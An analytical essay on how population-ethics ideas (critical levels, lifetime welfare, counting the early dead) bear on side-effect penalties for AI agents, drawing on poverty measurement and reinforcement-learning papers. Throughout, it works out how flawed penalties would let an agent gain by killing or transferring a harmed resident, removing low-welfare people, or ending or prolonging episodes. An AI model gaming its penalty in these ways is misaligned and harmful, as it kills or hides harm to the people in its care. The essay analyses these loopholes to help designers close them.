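*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1995) proposes an axiom that lets an agent keep the dead in the count without needing information about everyone who has ever lived. The axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, requires that the ranking of the options open at a given time not depend on the lifetime welfare of people who have already died. In the paper's model, outcomes can differ in people's birth dates and lengths of life as well as in their number and lifetime welfare. The axiom leads to the critical-level generalized family, as existence independence does.

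In a care home, the axiom would mean the agent doesn't need to find out how earlier residents fared. But if Ben dies because of the agent's choice, the agent would still have to count him, because his life goes differently under the two options. Software that deletes a resident's record on the day of death leaves out Ben along with the earlier residents.

The 1995 paper also shows that its framework rules out social discounting, which gives less weight to later welfare. Blackorby and colleagues later explained why strong Pareto rules it out. If the same person is born earlier in one outcome and later in another, but has the same lifetime welfare in both, the axiom makes those outcomes equally good.

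Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss 20 steps from now has 12% of the weight of the same loss today, so the agent gains by postponing harm. A designer who wants to count welfare over whole lives has to exempt the penalty from the discount or set $\gamma$ to 1.

### A death that lowers the penalty

A side-effect penalty makes the problem worse because it adds up losses. Suppose Ben has lived five of his ten periods and would have a welfare of 0.5 in each of the remaining five, but an action by the agent lowers this to 0.2. His life is still worth living. The table compares two ways of calculating the penalty. One adds up the losses in each period to whoever is alive then, and the other takes the fall in Ben's lifetime welfare.

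| What happens to Ben | His lifetime welfare | Sum of losses while he is alive | Fall in lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmed, lives on | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmed, dies one period later | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Dies at once, unharmed until then | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The per-period penalty falls by 1.2 when Ben dies, and the agent would have incurred no penalty by killing him at the outset. The lifetime penalty rises with each period of life he loses. Adding up the per-period losses over a long time doesn't solve the problem, because the sum includes nothing for Ben after his death.

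But lifetime accounting counts a period without Ben as 0, so it has the same defect as an absence level of 0. If the harm lowers his welfare to −0.2 per period, his lifetime total falls by 3.5 if he lives on and by only 2.7 if he dies one period later. A designer would still need a flat penalty for causing a death.

Many penalties use value functions, which estimate only future reward. This is enough for a plain sum of losses, since Ben's past welfare of 2.5 is the same whatever the agent does and cancels out. His death then counts as a loss of all his remaining welfare, provided the designer keeps him on the list with a future value of 0.

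The timing needs more care. If the agent pays the full difference between value functions at every step, one lasting harm counts several times over. Ben's remaining loss is 1.5 when the harm begins, then 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which makes 4.5 in total. A designer can avoid this by charging only for changes in the forecast. Let $D_t$ be the total fall in lifetime welfare that the agent forecasts at step $t$, with $D_0 = 0$, and let the penalty at each step be the increase since the step before. Over $T$ steps without discounting,

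$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (D_t - D_{t-1}) = D_T$$

The agent incurs a penalty of 1.5 when it harms Ben and another 0.8 if he dies a period later, for the total of 2.3 in the table. If the software instead dropped him from the list when he died, $D_t$ would fall to zero, which would cancel the earlier 1.5 penalty.

### When poor people die, measured poverty falls

Kanbur and Mukherjee pointed out that official poverty statistics already contain this error, and one of their examples shows that looking at lifetimes isn't enough to remove it. Two populations are alike except that the poorest person in the second dies after one period instead of two. In the second period, poverty is lower in the second population by any standard measure. Even if we measure each person's poverty over the periods they actually lived, it is still no higher in the second population than in the first. As in Ben's case, this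 happens because the person who died has no further periods of poverty to record.

This is why Kanbur and Mukherjee assign an income to the years lost to an early death. If that income equals the poor person's former income, the death leaves measured poverty unchanged, and if it is lower, measured poverty rises.

In their numerical example, a normal life lasts 100 years, and each missing year is assigned an income of zero. In the first population, 20% of people are poor and live for 50 years. In the second, 15% are poor and live for 30 years. The corrected measure is $20\% \times 0.5 = 10\%$ for the first population and $15\% \times 0.7 = 10.5\%$ for the second, so the population with the smaller share of poor people counts as poorer. The poor in this example earn exactly enough to reach the poverty line, so these figures come entirely from missing years and depend heavily on the assumed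 length of a normal life. If it were more than 110 years, the first population would count as poorer.

The Belgian study by Lefebvre and colleagues shows how much such choices matter in practice. In Wallonia, the official poverty rate among people aged 60 or over was 18.9% for men and 21.6% for women. But Walloon men die earlier than women, and when the researchers also counted everyone who had died early as living on the indifference income, which they put at 284 euros a year, the rates became 31.9% for men and 29.4% for women.

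Their results also show a risk of using relative standards. Adding the missing people at their former incomes raises the poverty rate by about one percentage point if the poverty line stays fixed. But Belgium's line is 60% of the median income, and the added people lower the median. Recalculating the line gives a rate of 20.5%, slightly below the official 20.8%. A penalty that measured Ben's loss against the average of those around him could go wrong in a similar way, because the agent's effects on other people would change that average.

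Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a government's choice between giving money to the elderly poor and offering free health care to people on low incomes. The money lowers the official old-age poverty rate, while the health care raises it because more poor people live to old age. Lefebvre and colleagues give no evidence that any government has made the choice on these grounds, but an agent rewarded for lowering the official rate would have an incentive to choose the money.

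Baland and Decerf estimate that leaving out early deaths understated total deprivation in the world in 2014 by at least 30%. Leaving them out can also change comparisons between countries. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2018), in *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy*, cite a case in which old-age poverty is higher in Portugal than in Estonia before correcting for early deaths and lower afterward.

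They studied France between 1820 and 2010, using a model of overlapping generations to estimate what poverty would have been if everyone had survived as well as the richest group. At a poverty line of one dollar a day, standard poverty rates for the early nineteenth century were about 3 percentage points too low, so economic growth reduced poverty by more than those rates suggest.

The model was necessary because people who survive change the economy for everyone else. More workers share the same capital, which lowers incomes, but people who expect to live longer save more, which raises incomes. In theory, the correction could therefore go in either direction, although in France the first effect was stronger. The baseline of a side-effect penalty involves the same difficulty, because to estimate the harm of a death, the agent has to forecast how everyone would have fared had the person lived.

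The agent also has to forecast how the person's own life would have changed. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2017), in *Missing Poor and Income Mobility*, question the assumption that people who died early would have kept their last income. In their example, equal numbers of young people have low, middle and high incomes, and only the low-income group is poor. Half of the poor group, three-quarters of the middle group and all of the rich group reach old age, and all the survivors are rich by then. Nobody is poor in old age, and nobody would have been if everyone had survived. A correction that assigns the dead their last income still gives a poverty rate of 16.7%. In data for 12 European countries, allowing for upward mobility made the correction smaller, by amounts that varied considerably between countries.

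Downward mobility has the opposite effect. In *Counting the missing poor in pre-industrial societies*, Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere find that for England and France before industrialisation, even whether the error is positive or negative depends on how much downward mobility there was. An agent likewise underestimates Ben's loss if it kills him during an unusually bad period and assumes the rest of his life would have been just as bad.

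### Episodes that end too soon or never

Within a training run, the number of time steps can vary as well as the number of people. When an agent's score is an undiscounted sum of rewards, one more step at reward $r$ changes it by $r$, just as one more person at welfare $r$ changes total welfare by $r$. The critical level for a time step is therefore zero, and the agent gains by prolonging the episode if the rewards are positive and by ending it if they are negative. In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues described this problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a paper on imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. In one common method, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a piece of behaviour came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward the higher $D$ is. The formulas $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$ both meet this condition, but the first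 is always positive, so the agent does better in longer episodes, while the second is always negative, so it does better in shorter ones.

They showed how strong the effect can be by leaving the discriminator untrained, so that it gave everything a probability of 0.5 and the agent earned the same positive reward at every step. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score there without seeing any demonstrations, because staying upright earned it more reward. On tasks that a robot arm should finish quickly, the always-positive formula failed despite 600 human demonstrations.

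Their remedy is the learned reward for the state after an episode ends. It fills in the missing steps much as Kanbur and Mukherjee fill in missing years. Another approach is to train agents to be neutral about episode length.

If a side-effect penalty applies at every step for as long as Ben is worse off, the agent can reduce the total by ending the episode early. An agent penalized only at the end can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues warn about this second case. Their agent receives the value of other people's future only when it finishes, so if that value is negative, the agent can delay or avoid receiving it by carrying on.

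Their Proposition 1 shows that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to finish eventually from any state. Every optimal policy then finishes with probability 1. If a policy has some chance of running for ever from some state, its value there is minus infinity, because the negative rewards never stop adding up. A policy that is sure to finish has a finite value, even if the ending is very bad for other people, so it is better.

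The proof needs rewards to be undiscounted. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 at each step, it can finish in one step, and the ending is worth −20 to the others, with both caring coefficients at 1. Without discounting, finishing scores −21 and continuing for ever scores minus infinity. With $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing scores $-1 - 0.9 \times 20 = -19$, but continuing for ever scores −10, so the agent never finishes. The proof also needs the coefficient on the agent's own reward to be positive, since otherwise waiting doesn't lower the score.

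Lifetime accounting fits the proposition's condition that rewards are not discounted, but the condition that they are negative is harder to meet. The proposition doesn't cover a care robot that earns a positive reward for every hour of useful work. The designer could set a fixed end time there, or penalize a harm as soon as the agent forecasts it, so that continuing the episode no longer postpones the penalty.

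### An agent that sees only part of a life

A robot's episode may last an hour, while the people around it have decades to live. Almost all of the loss from a death therefore falls after the episode, so counting welfare over whole lives requires the agent to forecast welfare it will never observe. It does not need to know people's past welfare, at least when the penalty is a plain sum of losses.

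The agent does need to know the past if the designer wants to give priority to people whose lives go badly. The earlier transformation $g$, for example, doubles negative welfare. Halfway through her life, Ada has had 4 and can expect another 4. Another resident can also expect 4 but has had −4.5, for a lifetime total of −0.5. A loss of 1 should count as 1 for Ada and 2 for the other resident. A value function that counts only future welfare assigns 4 to both, so the agent would treat the losses as equal.

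Applying a concave $g$ to remaining welfare would give priority to the wrong people. At the start of her last period, Ada has only 0.8 welfare left, while Cy, a newborn, has 1. The rule would treat Ada as worse off than Cy, although her whole life is worth 8 and his is worth 1.

An agent may also mistake a person it has not met before for one who has just come into existence. Suppose the penalty for adding a person is the amount by which their welfare falls below 2, and Ada moves into the care home at the start of her last period. An agent that counts only the welfare of 0.8 it expects her to have in that period would incur a penalty of 1.2 for admitting her. Under lifetime accounting it would incur none, because Ada already existed and the move does not make her worse off.

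The software also has to handle people who leave. If the agent has lowered Ben from 0.5 to 0.2 per period and then transfers him to a home it cannot observe, the software has to fill in his missing readings. Using the usual average of 0.47 would shrink his recorded loss from 0.3 to 0.03 per period, so the agent would gain by transferring residents it had harmed. It is safer to keep the forecast from before the transfer until better information arrives. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest filling in a migrant's years outside the population with the poverty line, so that those years add nothing to measured poverty. Applied to the penalty, this would mean assuming that Ben had recovered on the day he left.

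## How could the critical level be set?

Most calculations so far set the critical level at 2. Choosing the number involves three questions that are easy to confuse. How well must a life go to be neutral for the person who lives it? How well must a life go for its addition to make the world neither better nor worse? What welfare number should a penalty use for an absent person, so that the agent gains nothing by removing people it has harmed or by creating bad lives?

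In the running example, a life is neutral for its owner at 0, and adding a life is neutral for the world at 2. The penalty needs an absence level of −5 for people the agent removes and 2 for people it adds, because no single level is safe in both cases. Surveys can help find the level at which a life is neutral for its owner, but the level at which adding a life is neutral for the world is a moral judgement. A safe absence level depends on how badly the agent could treat someone, so neither surveys nor moral philosophy can supply it alone.

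### Zero, a positive level or a vague one

Total utilitarianism counts a life's value to the world as equal to its welfare for the person living it, so its critical level is 0. Greaves points out that the rule has no definite meaning until someone fixes a zero point on the welfare scale, and theorists usually put it where life becomes worth living. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, treat this placement as a convention. The economist Partha Dasgupta instead gives a neutral life a negative number, so the sum of welfare on his scale doesn't measure what total utilitarianism values. If a neutral life is at −3, for example, a life at −1 is worth living but lowers the sum. An agent therefore can't apply a critical level of 2 until the designer has specified which life gets 0.

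Blackorby and colleagues recommend a critical level above neutrality, to avoid the repugnant conclusion. This doesn't settle how far above, and Greaves explains why the number is hard to choose. Under any critical-level rule, some enormous population with lives barely above $c$ is better than any given population of excellent lives. If $c$ is low, those lives are hardly worth living, and the rule improves little on total utilitarianism. If $c$ is high, adding people with good lives that fall below $c$ lowers the value. With $c = 6$, adding ten people at 5 lowers it by 10, while adding one person at −3 lowers it by only 9.

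The philosopher John Broome holds that there is one neutral level for adding people but that it is vague, much as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Suppose the vague zone runs from 1 to 3. Adding someone at 5 definitely makes the world better, and adding someone at 0 definitely makes it worse. For someone at 2, it is indeterminate whether the addition makes the world better or worse. On a critical range, by contrast, it is true that neither outcome is better. A designer who agrees with Broome must either pick a number or restrict the agent to conclusions that hold for every number in the zone.

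$c$ can also be found indirectly. Blackorby and colleagues study a planner who divides a fixed resource equally and decides how many people will share it. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that the planner's choices fit a critical-level generalized rule exactly when two conditions hold. First, multiplying the resource by any factor must multiply the best population size by the same factor. Second, if the planner is willing to have nobody at some resource level, they must choose nobody at every lower level. The first condition implies that the best amount per person doesn't depend on the size of the resource.

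So a designer could start from a living standard and work back to the critical level. The following step is original. Take the earlier welfare function, $u(y) = 1 - 1/y$, where $y$ is consumption in units of subsistence. At the best population size, one more person adds $u(y) - c$, and the others lose $y\,u'(y)$ by sharing with that person. Setting these equal gives

$$c = u(y) - y\,u'(y) = 1 - \frac{2}{y}$$

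Someone who thinks that two units each is best has a critical level of 0. Someone who prefers three units has $c = 1/3$, and someone who prefers ten has $c = 0.8$, on a scale where no life reaches 1. Many people may find it easier to say how well off people should be than how good a life must be to improve the world. But the implied critical level depends heavily on the welfare function, and people may prefer comfortable living standards for other reasons, such as concern for the environment.

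### Surveys of the neutral point

Wellbeing researchers have tried to find the neutral point by asking people. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* defines it as the level at which existence and non-existence have equal value for the person. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates on scales from 0 to 10, some converted from scales up to 100.

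| What the researchers asked | Respondents | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| At what point on the ladder life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| How they would trade length of life against quality | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| How they compare policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
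| At which level they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| How they compare policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| Which level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The survey wording matters most. The estimates of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute. People apparently think a life can be worth living even if it is well short of satisfying. The British government's guidance on valuing wellbeing cites the figure of 2, which comes from an unpublished study with 75 respondents.

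The eight estimates average 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. The weighted figure is less reliable than it looks, because one unpublished survey supplied both samples of 1,800, which together carry 88% of the weight. Without that survey, the weighted average of the other six is 3.41. The survey also combined several definitions of wellbeing. However, it is the only one that asked about non-existence, which comes closest to asking about the critical level, and the answer was only 0.15 points above the answer about dying.

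Small differences in the neutral point have large effects on the value of a life. Researchers often measure the benefit of saving someone in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is one point of wellbeing on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. Leaving out the grief that others are spared, the benefit is

$$\sum_{t} (W_t - N)(1-\delta)^t$$

where $W_t$ is wellbeing in year $t$, $N$ is the neutral point and $\delta$ is a discount rate. Dupret and Plant take a person who would live another 30 years at 7 and ignore discounting. Saving that person is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

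Because the formula subtracts the neutral point $N$ every year, an error in $N$ grows with the length of the life. Eighty years at 4 give a lifetime welfare of 160 if $N$ is 2 and −80 if it is 5. No plausible adjustment to $c$ could make up for that difference.

Dupret and Plant think the midpoint and the bottom of the scale are both open to objection as neutral points. A neutral point of 5 implies that it would be bad to extend the lives of the substantial number of people worldwide who report a life satisfaction below 5. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony, since nobody can report a score below 0. Any number in between avoids these extremes, but there is no theoretical reason to choose it.

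Dupret and Plant suggest that the neutral point depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing consists of happiness, a life is neutral when the person is on average neither happy nor unhappy, which might well be at 5 on a happiness scale. If it consists of a person's own judgement of their life, it may be up to each individual to say where life stops being worth continuing. The two views need not conflict, because people who report a life satisfaction of 2 may be about neutral in happiness, which would explain why so many respondents put the neutral point at 2. Dupret and Plant recommend that analysts show how their results change with the neutral point.

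### A critical level in dollars

Economists usually have better data on consumption than on wellbeing. Cockburn, Duclos and Zabsonre (2014), in *Is global social welfare increasing*, asked whether the world was better off in 2005 than in 1990, given that it had many more people. They looked for the critical levels at which every critical-level generalized rule gives the same answer, however it transforms consumption, instead of choosing one level themselves.

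*Is the value of humanity increasing*, an earlier draft by Cockburn, Duclos and Zabsonré (2012), sets out the method. As in the proof of the critical-level theorem, it adds imaginary people at the critical level to the 1990 population until that population is as large as the one in 2005. It then compares the number of people below each possible consumption line. If 2005 has no more people below any line than the enlarged 1990 population, 2005 is at least as good under every rule in the family. For lines below the critical level, the imaginary people don't count as poor, so 2005 passes only if the actual number of poor people has not risen. For higher lines, they add to the 1990 count, which makes the test easier for 2005 to pass.

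The draft covers 173 countries with 95% of the world's population. For most developing countries, the researchers had only grouped survey data, from which they generated 1,000 artificial individuals per survey. They used economic growth figures to fill in missing years.

In the published version, world welfare rose between 1990 and 2005 for any critical level up to $1,248 of consumption per person per year. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the limit is $147. At higher critical levels, welfare fell under some rules in the family.

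To judge whether these limits are high or low, we need an estimate of a neutral income. The draft cites estimates of bare subsistence of about $420 and of $570 to $640, and one study's estimate that people are indifferent between being alive and being dead at about $486. All are far below $1,248, so the finding for the world would hold even at a critical level two and a half times that indifference income. But they are above $147, so whether welfare rose in Sub-Saharan Africa depends on the rule.

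A high critical level can also make a decline in welfare certain. In the draft, whose headline figures the researchers later revised, welfare fell in a group of 25 countries in Europe, Central Asia and Africa for every critical level of $566 or more. The result is less clear for Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Mali, because the share of poor people there fell while their number rose. With a critical level of $650, welfare is higher in 2005 than in 1990 under a plain sum, but lower under a moderate aversion to inequality. Even a designer who knew $c$ exactly would sometimes get opposite answers from different shapes of $g$.

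These figures describe yearly consumption among the living, so early deaths distort them as they distort poverty statistics.

### Rewards without a zero

An AI that learns what people want from their behaviour faces a harder problem than economists do, because behaviour may contain no information about where zero lies. The calculations below are original, but they rest on standard facts about rewards.

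Suppose a designer models each person's life as an endless task with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.10 per step, values lie between −5 and 10, which is the scale used here. Steady rewards of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01 give Ada, Ben and Cy their values of 8, 5 and 1. Now add a constant $k$ to every reward. The value of every policy rises by

$$k + \gamma k + \gamma^2 k + \dots = \frac{k}{1-\gamma}$$

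The best policy stays the same because all policies gain equally. Ben would behave the same way with either set of rewards, so we can't tell which set is right by watching him. But with $k = 0.05$, all values shift by 5.

| Constant added to each reward | Ada | Ben | Cy | Whom the agent gains by removing if $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3 | 0 | −4 | Ben and Cy |
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 | Cy |
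| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 6 | nobody |

A learning algorithm could return any of these three rows, since they fit the behaviour equally well. If the designer instead models lives as finite and doesn't discount, the shift is $k$ times the number of steps a person has left. The shift is 5 for someone with 100 steps left and 50 for someone with 1,000, and this difference can even change who looks better off.

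Asking people to compare short clips of behaviour, a common way to train AI systems, doesn't help if the clips have equal length. The usual model says that a judge prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards in the two clips. A constant adds the same amount to both totals and cancels.

Like adding a constant, potential-based shaping can change the reward without changing behaviour. It assigns each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If $\Phi$ is bounded, all the added terms over an endless sequence of steps from a state $s_0$ cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's total reward from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

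But the values change by different amounts in different states, so this ambiguity can also hide losses. Suppose Ben's value is 5 in a good state and 2 in a bad one. With a potential of 3 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, both values become 2, and a penalty that compares them registers no loss. The loss is now in the reward for moving from one state to the other. Designers can rule out many such changes by requiring rewards to depend only on the current state, or by observing the same person in environments that work differently, but neither method rules out an added constant.

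If only an additive constant remains uncertain, part of the penalty does not change. As with the shifted welfare scales earlier, losses to people who exist in both outcomes stay the same. The penalty for removing someone also stays the same if the designer sets the absence level at the bottom of the learned scale, which is the lowest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma$. For example, the penalty for removing Ben is $5 - (-5) = 10$ on the original scale and $10 - 0 = 10$ after the shift. The zero does matter for adding people, because an agent deciding whether Di's life would be good enough to create needs to know where her life would be neutral, and it can't infer that from her predicted behaviour.

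### Data that would fix the zero

Comparisons between streams of different lengths can reveal the constant, because the constant adds more to the longer stream. But they identify the right zero only if the judge treats the time missing from the shorter stream as worth nothing to the person. A judge comparing short video clips has no reason to think about this, so the question has to be about lives.

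This is what the time trade-off method does, and it produced the figure of 2 that the British guidance cites. Suppose a person is indifferent between ten years at a wellbeing of 8.4 and eight years at 10. If the scale is linear and the person doesn't discount the future,

$$10\,(8.4 - N) = 8\,(10 - N)$$

so the neutral point $N$ is 2. The answer is fragile. If the person had reported 8.5 instead of 8.4, $N$ would be 2.5, five times as large a change as the one in the report. Many answers from the same person, or comparisons with larger differences in length, would reduce the error.

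A person's choices between living and dying would also give some information about where zero lies on the welfare scale, but they are poor evidence in practice because people may go on living out of fear or for the sake of their children. It would also be wrong for a designer to arrange such choices to collect data.

Each person may also need their own anchor, because if an AI learns people's rewards separately, each reward has its own unknown constant. Knowing Ada's neutral point helps with Ben's only if they use the scale in the same way. The Happier Lives Institute lists this comparability, along with linearity, among the assumptions researchers need to estimate a policy's effects consistently. It adds that weighing length of life against quality also requires the neutral point.

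All of this determines the welfare level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. To find the critical level $c$, researchers would have to show people pairs of populations that are identical except for one additional person, and vary that person's welfare until respondents are indifferent between the two. The answers would express moral views about what makes the world better, which data about what people want for themselves cannot replace.

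### One level for every species?

A penalty that covers animals has to compare lives of very different lengths and kinds. In *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, Williamson (2021) argues that the theory faces serious objections whether it uses one critical level for all species or a separate level for each. He also rejects levels that vary between individuals.

A universal level works badly for short-lived animals. A mouse with a good life might have a lifetime welfare of only 0.5 because its life is short. If $c = 2$, every such mouse lowers the value of an outcome, so the agent would gain by exterminating contented mice.

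Separate levels avoid this. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, write the rule for two species, with $n$ members of one and $m$ of the other, as

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_{i\alpha} - c_\alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_{j\beta} - c_\beta)$$

where $\alpha$ stands for humans and $\beta$ for another species. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson propose a higher level for humans, on the ground that humans care about their own past and future and so have more integrated lives. But if the animals' level is 0, Williamson showed that the rule leads to what he calls the animal repugnant conclusion. For any number of humans with excellent lives, some much larger number of animals with lives barely worth living is better.

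Cato and Ishida prove that, when the human level is higher, this conclusion follows only if the animals' level is exactly 0. They don't think this solves the problem, because a similar one arises whenever the human level is well above the animals'. Enough animals just above their own critical level outweigh any human population. Suppose $c_\alpha = 2$ and $c_\beta = 0.5$. Ada contributes 6, and a mouse at 0.6 contributes 0.1, so 61 such mice outweigh Ada.

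A higher level for humans also means that equally good lives can count differently. If the level for cats is 0, a cat with welfare 1 adds 1 to the value of the outcome, while Cy, whose welfare is also 1, subtracts 1. An agent that maximised this value would gain 2 by replacing Cy with the cat. Cato and Ishida identify the underlying moral question as whether a human's existence is better than an animal's when both have the same welfare. They also doubt that biology can justify the higher level. Longer lives and more complex minds are facts, and drawing a conclusion about value from them requires a moral premise, such as that creatures should exercise the capacities typical of their kind.

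Setting the critical level higher for animals than for humans avoids the animal repugnant conclusion but leads to an animal version of the sadistic conclusion. Cato and Ishida find that giving one species absolute priority over the other avoids both conclusions but is speciesist.

The dilemma can also arise without anyone choosing a level for a species. In the formula, raising every animal's welfare number by $k$ has the same effect as lowering $c_\beta$ by $k$. If an AI learns the values of animals from their behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't determine the constant added to those values, then the constant it uses gives animals a separate critical level, even if the designer didn't intend one.

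### Acting without knowing the level

A designer who can't settle on a critical level can check whether it matters for the decision at hand. Under the plain critical-level rule, two outcomes $X$ and $Y$ with different numbers of people are equally good when $c$ equals

$$\frac{\text{total welfare in } X - \text{total welfare in } Y}{\text{people in } X - \text{people in } Y}$$

The larger population is better if the critical level is below that number, and worse if it is above. Cockburn and colleagues report that total consumption in developing countries rose from $4,430 billion to $7,870 billion between 1990 and 2005, and average consumption from $1,068 to $1,524. These figures imply about a billion more people and a break-even level of roughly $3,400. If consumption measured welfare, the plain rule would count the change as a loss only if the critical level were higher than that.

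Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, offer a test that also works when the designer doesn't know how much priority to give the worse off, because it covers every increasing, concave $g$. The designer pads the smaller population with people at $c$, as before, then orders everyone in each population from worst off to best off and compares the running totals. If one population's running total is never lower, that population is at least as good under every such $g$, but if the totals cross, the ranking depends on $g$.

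In their example, one population has welfare levels of 5, 5, 10, 15 and 25, and the other has −20, 0, 20 and 40. With $c = 10$, a fifth person with a welfare level of 10 joins the smaller population.

| Running total after | 1 person | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger population | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Smaller population, with one person at 10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 50 |

The larger population does better at every step. It continues to do at least as well until $c$ reaches 20, when both final totals are 60. Above 20, the test can't rank the two populations.

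Trannoy and Weymark prove that if the designer knows only that $c$ lies in some interval, testing the two endpoints is enough. The test is hardest for the larger population to pass when $c$ is high, because the imaginary people then add more to the smaller population's total. So if the larger population passes at the top of the interval, it passes everywhere in it. For the smaller population, the test is hardest at the bottom. Trannoy and Weymark recommend using an interval particularly for work with incomes, since no critical income is an obvious choice.

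The test shows whether $c$ matters, but the rules' agreement doesn't protect individuals. If the agent takes the shortcut that harms Ben and offsets his loss by creating Di at 5, the outcome passes the test for every $c$ up to 2.

Another approach is to give each possible answer a probability. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider a decision maker who is unsure which population theory is right and maximises expected moral value, weighting the value of an option under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method pushes the choice towards the options that rank highest under total and critical-level theories, even if the decision maker thinks those theories unlikely.

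An invented case shows why. Ten people have an average welfare of 5, and the agent can either raise each person's welfare by 1 or add newcomers with a welfare of 4. Under the total rule, the improvement is worth 10 and adding $N$ newcomers is worth $4N$. Under the average rule, the improvement is worth 1 and adding newcomers is a loss, which stays below 1 however many there are. Multiplying the average rule's values by ten makes the improvement worth 10 under both rules, so that the two can be compared. With 95% confidence in the average rule and 5% in the total rule, adding newcomers has the higher expected value once there are at least 93 of them. This result depends partly on the exchange rate between the theories, but with enough newcomers any fixed rate leads to the same choice.

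If the designer is confident in the plain critical-level rule and unsure only about the level, the method becomes very simple. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the level is $c_j$. Then

$$\sum_j p_j \sum_i (w_i - c_j) = \sum_i (w_i - \bar c), \qquad \bar c = \sum_j p_j c_j$$

so the agent behaves as if it knew that the level was $\bar c$. Someone who thinks 0 and 4 equally likely would use 2, and the agent would again gain by removing Cy.

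This treats errors in both directions as equally serious, which a designer of penalties has good reason to reject. If the agent uses a level of 2 when the true level is 0, it may remove people whose lives are worth living. If the true level is 4, the penalty may fail to discourage some additions that make the world slightly worse. A more cautious designer could use the two-level rule, with the top of the plausible interval as the level for additions. If that is 4, adding Di at 3 would incur a penalty of 1, which may be unwarranted, but the penalty for removing Cy would not depend on the critical level.

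## Which impossibility theorems still bind a penalty?

Even a designer who knew the right critical level would have to accept some rankings that most people find hard to believe. Philosophers and economists have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet all of a particular set of attractive conditions. A critical-level rule breaks some of these conditions, and a side-effect penalty breaks a different set because it gives no credit for benefits. A designer might welcome some of the penalty's failures.

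### Parfit's paradox

The theorems grew out of the mere addition paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. In a version with small numbers, population A has ten people, each with a welfare of 8. Population A+ has the same ten people at 8 and ten others at 4, who have no effect on the first ten. Population B has twenty people, all at 6.5.

A+ seems no worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody loses anything. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare (130 rather than 120), shared equally. If the ranking is complete, B is then better than A, although many people would say that A is better. We can repeat these two steps, starting from B, until we reach the repugnant conclusion that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than A.

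Under a critical-level rule with $c = 2$, every step holds as long as the newcomers have at least 2. The rule assigns 60 to A, 80 to A+ and 90 to B. The next step fails once everyone is down to 2.1 and the newcomers would have 1, because each newcomer would subtract more than an existing person contributes.

The step from A to A+ relies on the mere addition principle, which holds that adding people with lives worth living never makes an outcome worse if nobody else is affected. Greaves reports that many people reject this principle on reflection. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999), Arrhenius says that Parfit himself had doubts about cases in which the added people are much worse off than everyone else. A paradox with a disputed premise is easy to avoid by rejecting that premise, so Arrhenius looked for premises that are harder to reject.

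### Arrhenius's theorem

The best-known result appears in Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*: any ranking by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. He later collected six theorems in a book manuscript. Short proofs of all six come from Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, who also corrects a mistake in the sixth. The second theorem is the simplest to apply here. It says that no ranking meets these four conditions:

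- **Quality.** Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of people with lives barely worth living, whatever its size.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take some people at a high level and others at a low level, and any level in between. If there are enough people at the low level, putting everyone at the middle level is at least as good.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations have the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.
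- **Dominance Addition.** An outcome does not become worse if everyone in it gains and some people with lives worth living join them.

Dominance Addition is weaker than the mere addition principle because it applies only when the existing people also gain, but the four conditions together still produce a cycle.

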